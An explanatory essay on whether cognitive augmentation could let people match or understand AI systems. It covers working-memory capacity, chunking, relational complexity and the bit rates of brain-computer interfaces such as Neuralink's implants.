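# Can human cognitive augmentation close the gap with machine intelligence, and which limits of human reasoning would survive it?

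## What is the gap between people and machines, and what would closing it mean?

Cognitive augmentation is any means of improving a person's ability to think. It could be an outside tool, such as a notebook, or a change to the body, such as a brain implant that improved memory. Engineers and psychologists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, often under the name "intelligence amplification", and for most of that time they compared an augmented person with an ordinary one. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce results that no person reached first, including some that no person yet understands, so the question has become whether augmentation could help people match machines.

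In December 2026, AI systems outperform the best human specialists on some of the hardest intellectual work but remain unreliable at other work that professionals do every week. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which had solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Mathlib is its shared library of mathematics. At OpenAI, AI agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents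 ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

### Four differences

People and AI systems differ in speed, breadth of knowledge, quality of reasoning and how much they can consider at once. An augmentation may improve one of these without improving the others.

Speed is the easiest part of the gap to measure, but the figures are easy to misread. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected computers to pulse about a million times faster than the brain. Pulse rate is a poor guide to the speed of thought, and a better measure is how fast finished text comes out. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives 103 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, or about nine pages a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one). Yet the same model needs 44 minutes on average for a task in the firm's test suite,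 because it takes a great many steps to reach an answer. But an operator can run many copies of a model side by side, and a person can't be copied.

A model can hold far more text in view at one time than a person can. The limit for a model is its context window, which Artificial Analysis puts at a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, for Fable 5.2. The limit for a person is working memory, the small store that holds what they are thinking about at the moment. A reader on page 900 of a long book has in mind the present sentence, some recent ones and a general sense of the rest. The comparison is inexact, because a model with 1,500 pages in its window may still make poor use of page 900, and a person can draw on a lifetime of long-term memory.

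On breadth, Good guessed that nobody could learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. This is a generous estimate, since it requires learning a new statement every two and a half waking minutes for seventy years. He added that a machine could already store that many in the 1960s, and that he found human memory remarkable for its recall, the ability to find the relevant item. Current models can do much of this too. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a number theorist's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, which is probably more than any one specialist can readily recall.

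The quality of reasoning is how good its steps are, such as whether the reasoner picks a promising approach, spots a flaw, or invents the concept that makes a problem tractable. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished quality from speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He called a mind like ours that only ran faster "weakly" superhuman, and then asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. A thousand years of dog thoughts would probably not add up to one human insight. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's.

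People can partly make up for a lack of speed, working memory or knowledge with patience, paper and a library. It is much less clear what they could do about a shortfall in the quality of their reasoning steps, so it matters a good deal how much of the present gap with machines is of each kind.

Human reasoning is subject to cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a stated standard of good reasoning, as when a crossed-out higher price makes the price below it look like a bargain. Machines' abilities are uneven too. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that serves its models. Comparing people with machines is also not getting easier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, reports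 that the abilities of AI models are becoming harder to measure even as they grow.

### Three aims

People who disagree about whether augmentation could "close the gap" often have different aims in mind. One aim is to match the machine's performance. Another is to check that its results are correct. A third is to understand the results well enough to explain why they are true, answer what-if questions about them and use them in new cases.

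A person can match a machine's performance, check its answer or understand the answer without doing the other two, as a newspaper sudoku shows. A phone app can instantly fill the nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9. A teenager who types the same puzzle into a second app and copies out the result has matched the first app's performance, but she has no idea whether the grid is right, let alone why. Her grandfather, who has never managed to solve a hard sudoku, can check the answer completely by confirming that no digit repeats in any row, column or box and that no clue has been changed. A neighbour who sets sudokus for a living looks at only one corner. She can explain why a 7 has to go there, what would follow if a certain clue were different, and where the same pattern is likely to turn up tomorrow. She would need half an hour to solve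 the whole grid and has not looked at the rest of it, so she has neither matched the app nor checked its answer.

Understanding is less clearly separate than the other two. If the neighbour went on to explain every digit, she would have checked the grid in the process, so completely understanding a result includes checking it. But a result can be checked without being understood, in research mathematics as well as in a puzzle. The Lean checks on the Riemann proof establish that it is correct but, as Torres notes, do not explain it.

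Each aim also requires something different of an augmented person. Matching machines is the hardest, because all four differences would have to shrink, and machines keep improving while people augment themselves. Checking often requires no augmentation, because another program can do it, provided somebody can read the claim and has reason to trust the checker. Speed matters less for understanding, since a proof doesn't change and a mathematician may spend twenty years studying it. Understanding seems to depend much more on how much a person can consider at once and how well they reason about it.

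### The means on offer

The proposals fall into six groups.

- Implants. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Some use electrodes that a surgeon places in the head. Others read from outside the skull, which is safer and gives a coarser signal.
- Drugs, and stimulation of the brain with weak currents or magnetic pulses.
- Training, in the hope that practice at one mental task will improve others.
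- Genetic change, by choosing among embryos or editing genes. Most of these proposals would raise the abilities of people not yet born and leave everyone now alive as they are.
- Emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain.
- Outside tools, from pencil and notation to search engines and AI itself.

Some philosophers would object to the last entry. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, set out a common distinction between enhancements, which alter how a person functions, and mere tools. A calculator does a long multiplication for its user, who is no better at mathematics afterwards. They use a wider category, "intellectual augmentation", for both. It includes a BCI that sharpens attention by stimulating the brain and one that simply alerts the wearer whenever attention drifts. They acknowledge that the "extended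 mind" thesis, on which a tool can sometimes be part of a person's mind, may challenge the distinction.

The distinction hardly matters if the aim is to match machine performance, which requires only right answers. But it matters a great deal if the aim is understanding, because a tool can give good answers and still leave its user as ignorant as before.

### From symbiosis to the intelligence explosion

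In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote of amplifying intelligence much as engines amplify muscle. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the idea a working programme in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), proposing that computers take over the preparation for thinking while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He had kept a rough log of his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding papers, plotting graphs and converting other people's data. He acknowledged that the log covered only himself. In one case he spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, then needed a few seconds to see what they showed.

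Licklider also described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", meaning that information passes in and out of them slowly and with errors. Information is measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so twenty bits can pick one item out of about a million. A bit rate is the number of bits that pass each second. Douglas Engelbart's framework for augmenting human intellect followed in 1962.

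Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" of partnership first, which he said might last 10 years or 500. Good explained why the interim might end abruptly. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Until then, he thought, the best work would probably come from people and machines in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person imagination. He was not sure that imagination would remain a human strength, because much of what takes imagination for an amateur chess player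 is routine for a master, and machines are good at routine.

Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence could come from AI or from what he called Intelligence Amplification. He judged amplification very likely the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in human beings. Improving a working mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and then building one. He proposed mixed teams of people and programs at chess tournaments, better tools for groups, and direct links to the brain. He thought a link carrying even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need a vast web of electrodes in exactly the right places. He thought adding a fast new channel to those the brain already has would be much harder still.

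So far, building AI has proved quicker than amplifying human intelligence. Vinge's argument assumed that AI builders would first have to work out what minds are, but they didn't. Good was closer in 1965, when he suggested that a large artificial neural network, learning from reward and correction, might largely handle meaning without its designers having a detailed theory of it. But Vinge also expected AI research to contribute to amplification, and that expectation has some support now that AI is a powerful external tool.

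Licklider's division of labour has also lasted longer than Good's argument might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company is describing its own practice, which reflects what it chooses to delegate as well as what the agents can do.

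### The sceptical argument

Many people doubt that any of this could bring human understanding level with the machines. Their reasoning goes roughly like this.

1. To understand a hard result, a person must hold many of its parts in mind together.
2. Human capacity for this is small, and human judgement is biased.
3. No augmentation will change the capacity or the biases enough.
4. Therefore some of what machines discover will stay beyond human understanding.

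People tend to accept the argument's opening premise, that understanding a proof requires holding all of it in mind at once, without noticing. But readers understand novels without holding the whole book in mind, so perhaps people can also take in a proof a few parts at a time while long-term memory binds the parts into larger units. Research on working memory tests this idea and also shows how small working memory's capacity is. The record of what people have learned from machines that surpass them provides another test. Whether biased judgement belongs in the argument depends on which biases are accidents of the human brain and which are sensible shortcuts for any reasoner short of time.

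Testing the claim about augmentation requires evidence on each method separately: how fast information can pass between a brain and a computer, whether an implant can add memory or new abilities, what drugs, stimulation and training do in trials, how far genetic selection or emulation could go, and whether AI tools improve users' understanding or only their performance.

The conclusion could also be true for a reason unrelated to capacity. Some philosophers think a mind may be unable to form the concepts that a certain truth requires, and more memory would not help such a mind. Other limits, from mathematics and physics, apply to every reasoner, including machines, so they cannot be part of the gap between people and machines. The argument also leaves open whether augmented people could keep pace with AI in performance, because a person might come to understand everything a machine had found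 and still be years behind it.

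## How much can a person hold in mind at once, and does that limit what they can understand?

The usual test of working memory is to read out a list, one item a second, and ask the listener to repeat it. Most adults manage about seven digits. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, by the psychologist George Miller (1956), made the number famous, but Miller suspected that its appearance in several kinds of experiment was only a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

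Miller was more confident about the unit in which the memory limit should be measured. People can remember about seven decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits of information each, or about 23 bits in total. If working memory held a fixed amount of information, people would also remember about 23 binary digits (noughts and ones), which carry one bit each, but only two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, which carry about 10 bits each. They actually remember about nine binary digits and five words. Miller concluded that memory holds a roughly fixed number of familiar units, which he called chunks, however much information each one contains. A chunk is a group of items that long-term memory has tied together, so that working memory treats it as one.

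People can probably hold fewer than seven chunks in mind, because those who hear a list of digits tend to join some of them into pairs and triples. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gathered experiments that made such grouping difficult. In some, a large display flashed too briefly for anyone to group its contents. In others, people had to repeat a single word over and over, which stopped them from silently rehearsing the list. The estimates ranged from three to five chunks and averaged about four.

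In one common test, a screen shows N coloured squares for a moment, goes blank and shows them again, and the viewer says whether a particular square has changed colour. Someone who remembers k of the squares will be right about those and will guess about the rest. The guesses cancel out in a simple formula:

k = N × (hit rate + correct-rejection rate − 1)

The hit rate is the share of real changes that the viewer notices, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of unchanged squares that the viewer calls unchanged. With eight squares, a hit rate of 70% and a correct-rejection rate of 80%, k is 8 × (0.7 + 0.8 − 1), or 4.

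Some researchers put the limit higher than four. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) list estimates of five, six and more, and report five experiments on why the estimates differ. People scored higher on the squares test when the squares stayed up for five seconds instead of 120 milliseconds, probably because they had time to group them. In another test, people learned a separate key for each of nine visual features, then responded to figures that combined several. This gave an estimate about one unit higher than the brief squares test. Morra and colleagues think both tests draw on the same capacity, but that people use one unit of it to keep the procedure in mind during the squares test. If they are right, the disagreement between estimates of four and seven is partly about what to count.

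Psychologists also disagree about why the limit exists. On the "slot" account, working memory has a few compartments, each holding one object. But *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* (2024) notes that people remember plain shapes better than intricate ones, which is hard to explain if any object fills one slot. On a rival account, people spread a fixed supply of attention over everything they are trying to remember, so each memory becomes vaguer as the number of objects grows. On a third view, which *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory?* traces to the psychologist Klaus Oberauer, memories of which colour went with which shape interfere with one another, and there is no maximum number of objects.

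The evidence doesn't settle whether the slot account or the interference account is right, and the answer matters for anyone hoping to expand working memory. Adding a slot would clearly help if the slot account is right, but on the interference account, extra storage would do little unless its contents stayed distinct from everything already there.

### Variables that have to be considered together

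People can write digits down, so a short digit span doesn't limit what they can understand. The more serious worry is how many things a person can relate to one another, even when all of them are visible. Raemon (2019), in *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"*, described this difficulty with a colleague's diagram of what makes teams productive. Any part of it made sense, but the whole was too complicated to explain, even while looking at the drawing.

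In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed measuring how much a task requires a person to hold in mind by counting the interacting variables the person must consider at the same time in its hardest step. They call this number the task's relational complexity. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but none of them is complex in this sense. Choosing a restaurant can be complex, because the choice may depend on how much money the diner has, how important the occasion is and how hungry the diner is. The occasion has more influence on a rich diner than on a poor one, and hunger may make the diner extravagant unless money is really short. Together with the restaurant, these factors make four interacting variables, which Halford and colleagues think is about the most an adult can consider at once.

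The nine-word sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" overloads most readers. They have to hold three nouns in mind until the verbs arrive, then work out which goes with which. The difficulty comes from the arrangement of the sentence, since the same facts are easy to follow in "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept."

A fair test of the limit therefore needs a task that people can't easily rearrange. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) used statistical interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when icing improves carrot cake but not chocolate cake. The 30 participants were staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading such data. They completed sentences to match bar graphs of invented results. The experimenters kept the amount of text and the number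 of bars equal, for instance by comparing a pair of two-way interactions with one three-way interaction, so that the harder problems did not have more to read.

Participants were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions they did no better than chance. "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" was one comment on the four-way problems, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). (These counts leave out the outcome, which the restaurant example included.)

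An invented example gives some idea of the problems they faced. Suppose people score cakes out of ten and like fresh ones better than frozen ones. Among plain cakes, fresh ones score 1 point higher than frozen ones if they are chocolate and 3 points higher if they are carrot. Among iced cakes, the difference is 2 points for chocolate and 7 for carrot. So freshness matters more for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, by 2 points when the cakes are plain and by 5 when they are iced. This is a three-way interaction between freshness, flavour and icing, and most people can follow it, perhaps on a second reading.

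Now suppose those cakes were all low-fat, and that rich cakes had different results. The table shows by how many points fresh beats frozen.

| | Chocolate | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| Low-fat, plain | 1 | 3 |
| Low-fat, iced | 2 | 7 |
| Rich, plain | 2 | 6 |
| Rich, iced | 3 | 8 |

Icing widens the gap between carrot and chocolate more in low-fat cakes (by 3 points) than in rich ones (by 1 point). A reader who tries to see this at a glance, without working it out, will probably lose track of one comparison while making the next.

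Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave cake problems like these to 86 students, most of whom knew little about interactions. The text and graphs stayed on the screen throughout. Each student tried two problems of each kind.

| Problem | Students with both right, out of 86 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of two-way interactions | 75 | 24 seconds |
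| Three-way interaction | 65 | 36 seconds |
| Pair of three-way interactions | 63 | 52 seconds |
| Four-way interaction | 50 | 65 seconds |

Each problem had four possible answers, so someone guessing would get both problems right about one time in sixteen. More than half of these near-beginners got both right with four-way interactions. Accuracy falls gradually here, which fits the "soft limit" that Halford and colleagues described in 1998 better than it fits a fixed maximum. The case for a sharp limit depends on chance-level scores on five-way interactions in one experiment with 30 people, and Du and Sun didn't test beyond four-way interactions.

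Halford himself drew a much bolder conclusion. He told the university that four dimensions are the most that people can conceive of, and that we could not understand a five-dimensional world. But mathematicians work in five dimensions and more all the time, by letting algebra keep track of the coordinates. Arithmetic does the same for the cakes:

[(7 − 2) − (3 − 1)] − [(8 − 3) − (6 − 2)] = 3 − 1 = 2

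Every step involves only two numbers, so anyone with a pencil could work up to a ten-way interaction in the same way. The limit stops people from taking in the whole problem at once, but they can still work out the answer.

The pencil method has a drawback. Suppose fresh, rich, iced carrot cakes became less popular, and their lead over frozen ones fell from 8 points to 6. Someone who remembers only the results, 3 and 1, can't tell what would happen. They would have to go back to the table to find that icing now narrows the gap in rich cakes. Answering what-if questions is a large part of understanding, so a person can answer a four-way problem correctly and still understand it rather poorly.

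### What chunks can do, and how long they take to build

Cowan gives the example of the letters "fbicbsibmirs", which are far too many to remember singly. Someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS from long-term memory has only four things to hold. He calls each group a chunk, which he defines as a set of concepts with strong ties to one another and much weaker ties to anything else in mind.

People can also build chunks on purpose. Miller described a colleague, Sidney Smith, who trained himself to group binary digits and give each group a number. Taken three at a time, 101000100111001110 becomes 504716. With longer groups, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits after one hearing. Volunteers who studied such a code for five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than expected. The translation has to be almost automatic, or the next digits arrive while the listener is still translating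 the last ones.

The most famous trainee is Steve Faloon, whom Anders Ericsson recalled in Nautilus' *Not all practice makes perfect* as about as typical an undergraduate as he and William Chase could have hoped to find. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, report that more than 230 hours of practice raised his digit span from 7 to 79. Faloon was a runner, and he turned digits into race times, so that 3526 might become 35 minutes and 26 seconds. He then arranged the times in a structure so that he knew where to look for each. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, his span dropped back to about six. Practice had given him many chunks for digits but had not enlarged his working memory, which is a bad sign for programmes that promise to enlarge it by exercise.

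He doesn't seem to have had a special gift. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* (1987) describes two more people with average spans, who trained on strings of 80 to 90 digits. They learned to convert digits into historical dates or familiar objects and place these along an imagined route.

Other experts do something similar without intending to. Experienced telegraph operators could fall 15 or 20 words behind an incoming Morse message and still write it down correctly. Chase and Ericsson, who cite this case, also studied a mental calculator and a waiter with a trained memory. In the early 1980s they proposed that skilled people put new information straight into long-term memory, with labels that let them retrieve it almost at once. In 1995 Ericsson and the psychologist Walter Kintsch developed this into a theory of "long-term working memory" and applied it to ordinary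 reading. A reader who stops to answer the door can easily pick up the story again, because the story so far is in long-term memory and a few cues are enough to recover it.

If they are right, the sceptic's first premise is wrong as it stands, because a person only needs to hold a few cues in mind and be able to recover the parts of a proof from them.

But Faloon could recite 79 digits without understanding anything or relating any five of them to each other. To answer Halford, chunking must also help with relations, and it does, up to a point. Velocity is distance divided by time, so there are three variables to relate. A driver reads it from a speedometer as one, which leaves room to think about the bend ahead. But as *Planning Following Stroke* points out, the driver temporarily loses access to distance and time, and can't tell from the dial how the speed would change if either did. A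 physicist can switch between the two, treating velocity as one variable while working out momentum and relating it to distance and time again when the time taken matters. With enough practice, someone can explore a very large structure this way without ever considering more than a few things at once.

Building chunks takes a lot of practice. Faloon's 230 hours improved his memory only for digits. Ericsson and Charness (1994) report in *Expert Performance* that elite performers in many fields train hard for more than a decade. So human understanding could fall behind machine discovery even if people were capable of understanding every discovery, because machines might find things faster than people could build the chunks needed to think about them.

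### Problems that may not split

All this assumes that sensible parts exist. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* argues that the number of variables in a system is a poor guide to how hard it is to control, because people can usually adjust the inputs one after another. An emergency may leave no time for that. Halford worried that an overloaded member of a fire crew may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves something out, and so make the wrong decision.

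Other problems seem indivisible but can be broken into steps with a change of notation. Halford, Wilson and Phillips discuss this puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Everything in it seems to depend on everything else, but if we call today T, the first part becomes T − 2 + 5 = Friday. Today is three days before Friday, so it is Tuesday, and tomorrow is Wednesday.

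Even a problem whose answer depends on every variable may split into steps small enough to hold in mind. To tell whether an odd number of light switches in a row of twenty are on, a person has to check all of them, since the last one could change the answer. But a child can do this by walking along the row and saying "odd" or "even" at each switch, remembering only the last word. Computers work through much harder problems in a similar way, combining a few numbers at a time and storing the result. Any problem that a computer can solve therefore splits into steps that a person could follow with enough paper and time, though some problems would take several billion years.

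Splitting an argument into small steps makes it easier to check, at least in principle, but helps less with understanding, because the steps may not add up to anything a person would recognise as a reason. For example, a proof that works through ten thousand unrelated cases is easy to split, but it may not explain why the result is true.

Cowan defines a chunk as a group of elements with strong ties to one another and weak ties to anything outside the group. A problem might therefore be indivisible if its result depended on eight elements, each of which changed the significance of all the others, so that no three or four of them could form a chunk. New concepts often shorten a proof, but no new concept or notation would help here. A mind with room for ten chunks might see how the eight elements fitted together. A person could calculate with them and get the right answers, as with the cakes,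 but might never see why the answers came out as they did.

It is hard to name an established scientific result that people can't break into parts. This is weak evidence that there are none, because people discovered nearly all the established results and would have missed any of this kind. Results that machines found first are a fairer sample.

### Tokens are not chunks

Tokens and chunks are different kinds of unit, so it is meaningless to divide the million tokens in Claude Fable 5.2's context window by a person's four chunks and conclude that the model can hold 250,000 times as much in mind.

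The number of chunks in a statement depends on what a person already knows. For a number theorist, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one chunk, with a great deal of mathematics attached. For a newcomer it may be dozens, too many to make sense of at once. Likewise, two people who hear the same list of Miller's digits or words may divide it into different numbers of chunks. Tokens differ from chunks in this respect because software cuts text into tokens by a fixed rule, so the statement has the same number of tokens however much mathematics a model has learned.

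A context window is also more like an open book on a desk than like working memory. A person with a long enough book has just as much text available but is much slower at finding the right page. Models have an advantage there because they can draw on any part of the window while producing the next word. But having a page available doesn't mean a reader can relate what is on it to everything else. People had trouble doing this with Halford's graphs, even though the graphs were in front of them the whole time.

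The closest equivalent to the four-variable limit would be the number of variables a model can relate without writing anything down. The size of its context window doesn't measure this. Current models write out many intermediate steps before they answer hard questions, so they too seem to solve complex problems partly by splitting them up. Testing models on Du and Sun's cake problems, with written reasoning switched off and one more factor each time, would give a more useful comparison with people than counting tokens.

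## How fast can information pass between a brain and a computer?

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks people will fall behind AI largely because they express their thoughts so slowly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit a second over a whole day, while an AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) a second. He said that talking to us would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI, and that even a friendly one would get bored waiting for us to finish a sentence.

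Musk's remedy is an implant that widens the connection. He thought implants would reach 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million in about five years. He repeated the argument in September 2026, this time putting the human peak at about 100 bits a second. But he admitted that current devices are very far from the connection he has in mind, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

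His daily average is about right. Someone who speaks 15,000 words a day, at roughly six bits a word, produces 90,000 bits, or about one bit per second over 24 hours. But the average is low mainly because people spend most of the day not talking, and they would presumably talk all the time if the speed of speech were what limited them.

The comparison with machines is less fair, because the terabit figure measures raw traffic between computers, while the figure of one bit a second measures what people say after subtracting everything a listener could have guessed. Claude Fable 5.2 writes nine pages a minute, which comes to about 450 bits a second when counted in the same way as human speech. That is nearly thirty times as fast as a person talking, but far less than a trillion times.

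### From electrode to text

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person with a Neuralink implant in January 2024. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads sit right beside the neurons.

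When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which a nearby electrode picks up. A chip in the implant gathers the spikes into small packets and sends them to a computer by Bluetooth. To calibrate the system, the user spends about 20 minutes imagining particular movements, such as squeezing a hand, while software called a decoder learns which patterns of spikes go with which movement. The decoder can then use new spikes to move a cursor dozens of times a second, according to the investment firm Social Capital.

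A speech implant records from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw while the user tries to say a sentence, even if no sound comes out. Most systems work in two stages, according to *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*. First, a decoder estimates which phonemes (the separate sounds of a language) the user was attempting, and then a language model assembles them into sentences.

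The language model matters because the decoder makes many mistakes. The mouth makes almost the same movement for "p" as for "b", so the decoder may not be able to distinguish "pass the bread" from "bass the bread". The language model selects "pass" because it is far more likely in that phrase. Some of a speech implant's fluency therefore comes from the predictability of English rather than from the user's brain.

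### Counting bits

In the usual test of cursor control, one square lights up in a grid and the user tries to select it. The score is:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − incorrect selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. A selection conveys more bits on a bigger grid because it rules out more alternatives. The formula uses N − 1 because it treats one square as a delete key. It subtracts mistakes because the user would need a correct selection to undo each one.

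On a grid of 257 squares, each correct selection is worth 8 bits, because 256, one less than the number of squares, is 2⁸. A user who makes 75 correct selections and 5 mistakes in a minute scores 8 × (75 − 5) ÷ 60, or about 9.3 bits a second.

This is close to Arbaugh's best score in 2024, which was 9.51 bits per second. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* points out that the implant can send about 100,000 times as much data as that. So the implant can already send data out of the skull at about a megabit per second, the rate Musk was hoping for, but only about ten of those million bits convey what the user has chosen.

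For speech, the bit rate depends on how predictable the language is. If the 26 letters and the space appeared at random, each would carry about 4.75 bits. English carries only about one bit per character because readers can guess much of what comes next. After "Happy birthda", for example, the next letter adds almost no information. A word and the space after it take up about six characters, so 75 words a minute is about 7.5 characters, or 7.5 bits, a second.

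### Implants in late 2026

In October 2026 Neuralink reported that trial participant P15 had reached 11.32 bits a second with a cursor. On a grid of 257 squares, that would mean about 85 correct selections a minute with no mistakes. Łysoń (2026) reports in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that three participants beat the company's earlier record of 10.39. Neuralink says that 11.32 is better than most able-bodied people can manage. Antipov (2026) warns in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* that comparisons with other laboratories need care because laboratories use different tasks and counting methods.

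In 2024, Musk predicted that Neuralink would soon beat the record by orders of magnitude. Two years later, the company's best score is about a fifth higher than Arbaugh's.

Neuralink has made more progress with calibration. Brain signals drift, so a decoder may become unreliable within days, and participants were spending an average of 55 minutes a week retraining theirs. The company had collected more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants, most of them unlabelled. It trained software to find recurring patterns in the recordings and convert the drifting signals into steadier ones. Some participants now need only ten minutes of calibration a week. Łysoń reports that some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and that in one experiment a participant could use a decoder last calibrated about 20 months earlier.

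Neuralink also wants to pool recordings from many people so that a new user could start without calibration. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) provides some support for the idea. It describes a model trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people, which improved results on eight decoding tasks. But Neuralink's pooled models have not yet improved control in live use.

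Speech implants are at a similar stage. The first, second and fourth rows of this table draw on 江流川 (2026), *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, and the third on Constantin (2026), *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. The last column uses the conversion above and ignores errors.

| Team | Words a minute | Wrong words | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 6.2 |
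| UC San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | not given | 7.8 |
| UC Davis, 2026 | 56 | about 1% in controlled tests | 5.6 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 7.5 |

Speeds have hardly changed since 2023, but errors have become much rarer. Stanford's system got nearly one word in four wrong, while Neuralink's gets about one in seventeen wrong with the same vocabulary of 125,000 words. Neuralink's result comes from one participant in the first week of use, and the company hasn't said whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak. The trial is mainly meant to test whether the implant is safe and should eventually include about six people, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

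The UC Davis study, published in *Nature Medicine*, is the best evidence that a brain-computer interface can work in everyday life. Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and he works full time.

In those hours he produced about two million words with the implant that restored his speech, or roughly nine words a minute. The system can manage 56, so he must have spent much of the time listening, thinking or doing other things on his computer, like anyone else.

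The company Paradromics reported in September 2026 that its first participant, a Michigan woman in her 60s, could speak freely through its implant, but did not say how fast. In *Think Fast*, the company advertises a rate of more than 200 bits a second. That benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, and nobody has talked through it at close to that rate.

People who can type or speak reach similar speeds without an implant. At six bits a word, an ordinary typist doing 50 words a minute produces 5 bits a second, an expert doing 120 produces 12, and a narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 produces 16. The best speech implants are faster than ordinary typing and about half as fast as talking.

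### The case for ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour of almost every kind runs at about 10 bits a second. They found that people aren't much faster at tasks that hardly use the mouth or fingers, which they should be if the mouth and fingers were the bottleneck.

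Meister described the quantity to The Transmitter as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second. Only differences that matter to the task count, so a typist conveys information by choosing which key to hit, but not by hitting it harder or yawning.

One of their best examples is solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The player memorizes the cube before putting on the blindfold, so the looking and the moving happen separately. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the player spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which works out to 65 ÷ 5.5, or 11.8 bits a second. The solving took only slightly longer. If slow hands were the problem, players would memorize the cube almost at once and spend nearly all their time turning it.

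Memory competitions and video games give similar figures. One memory champion memorized the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits a second. Another memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. Top players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10 bits a second.

The senses take in far more information than the roughly 10 bits a second that a person acts on. A single cone cell, one of the light detectors in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second. Each eye has six million cones, which together can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, over a hundred million times the person's rate. The optic nerve, which carries the signals on from the eye, has a capacity of about 100 million bits a second. Even one neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can transmit about as many bits a second as the whole person acts on.

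Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is a rough estimate. Their own table puts reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and recognizing objects at 30 to 50. It puts speech at 13 if the listener is assumed to use everything said so far to predict what comes next, and at 39 if the listener is assumed to use only the previous syllable. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure of 10 is contested and puts the rate of step-by-step thought at tens of bits a second, which seems safer.

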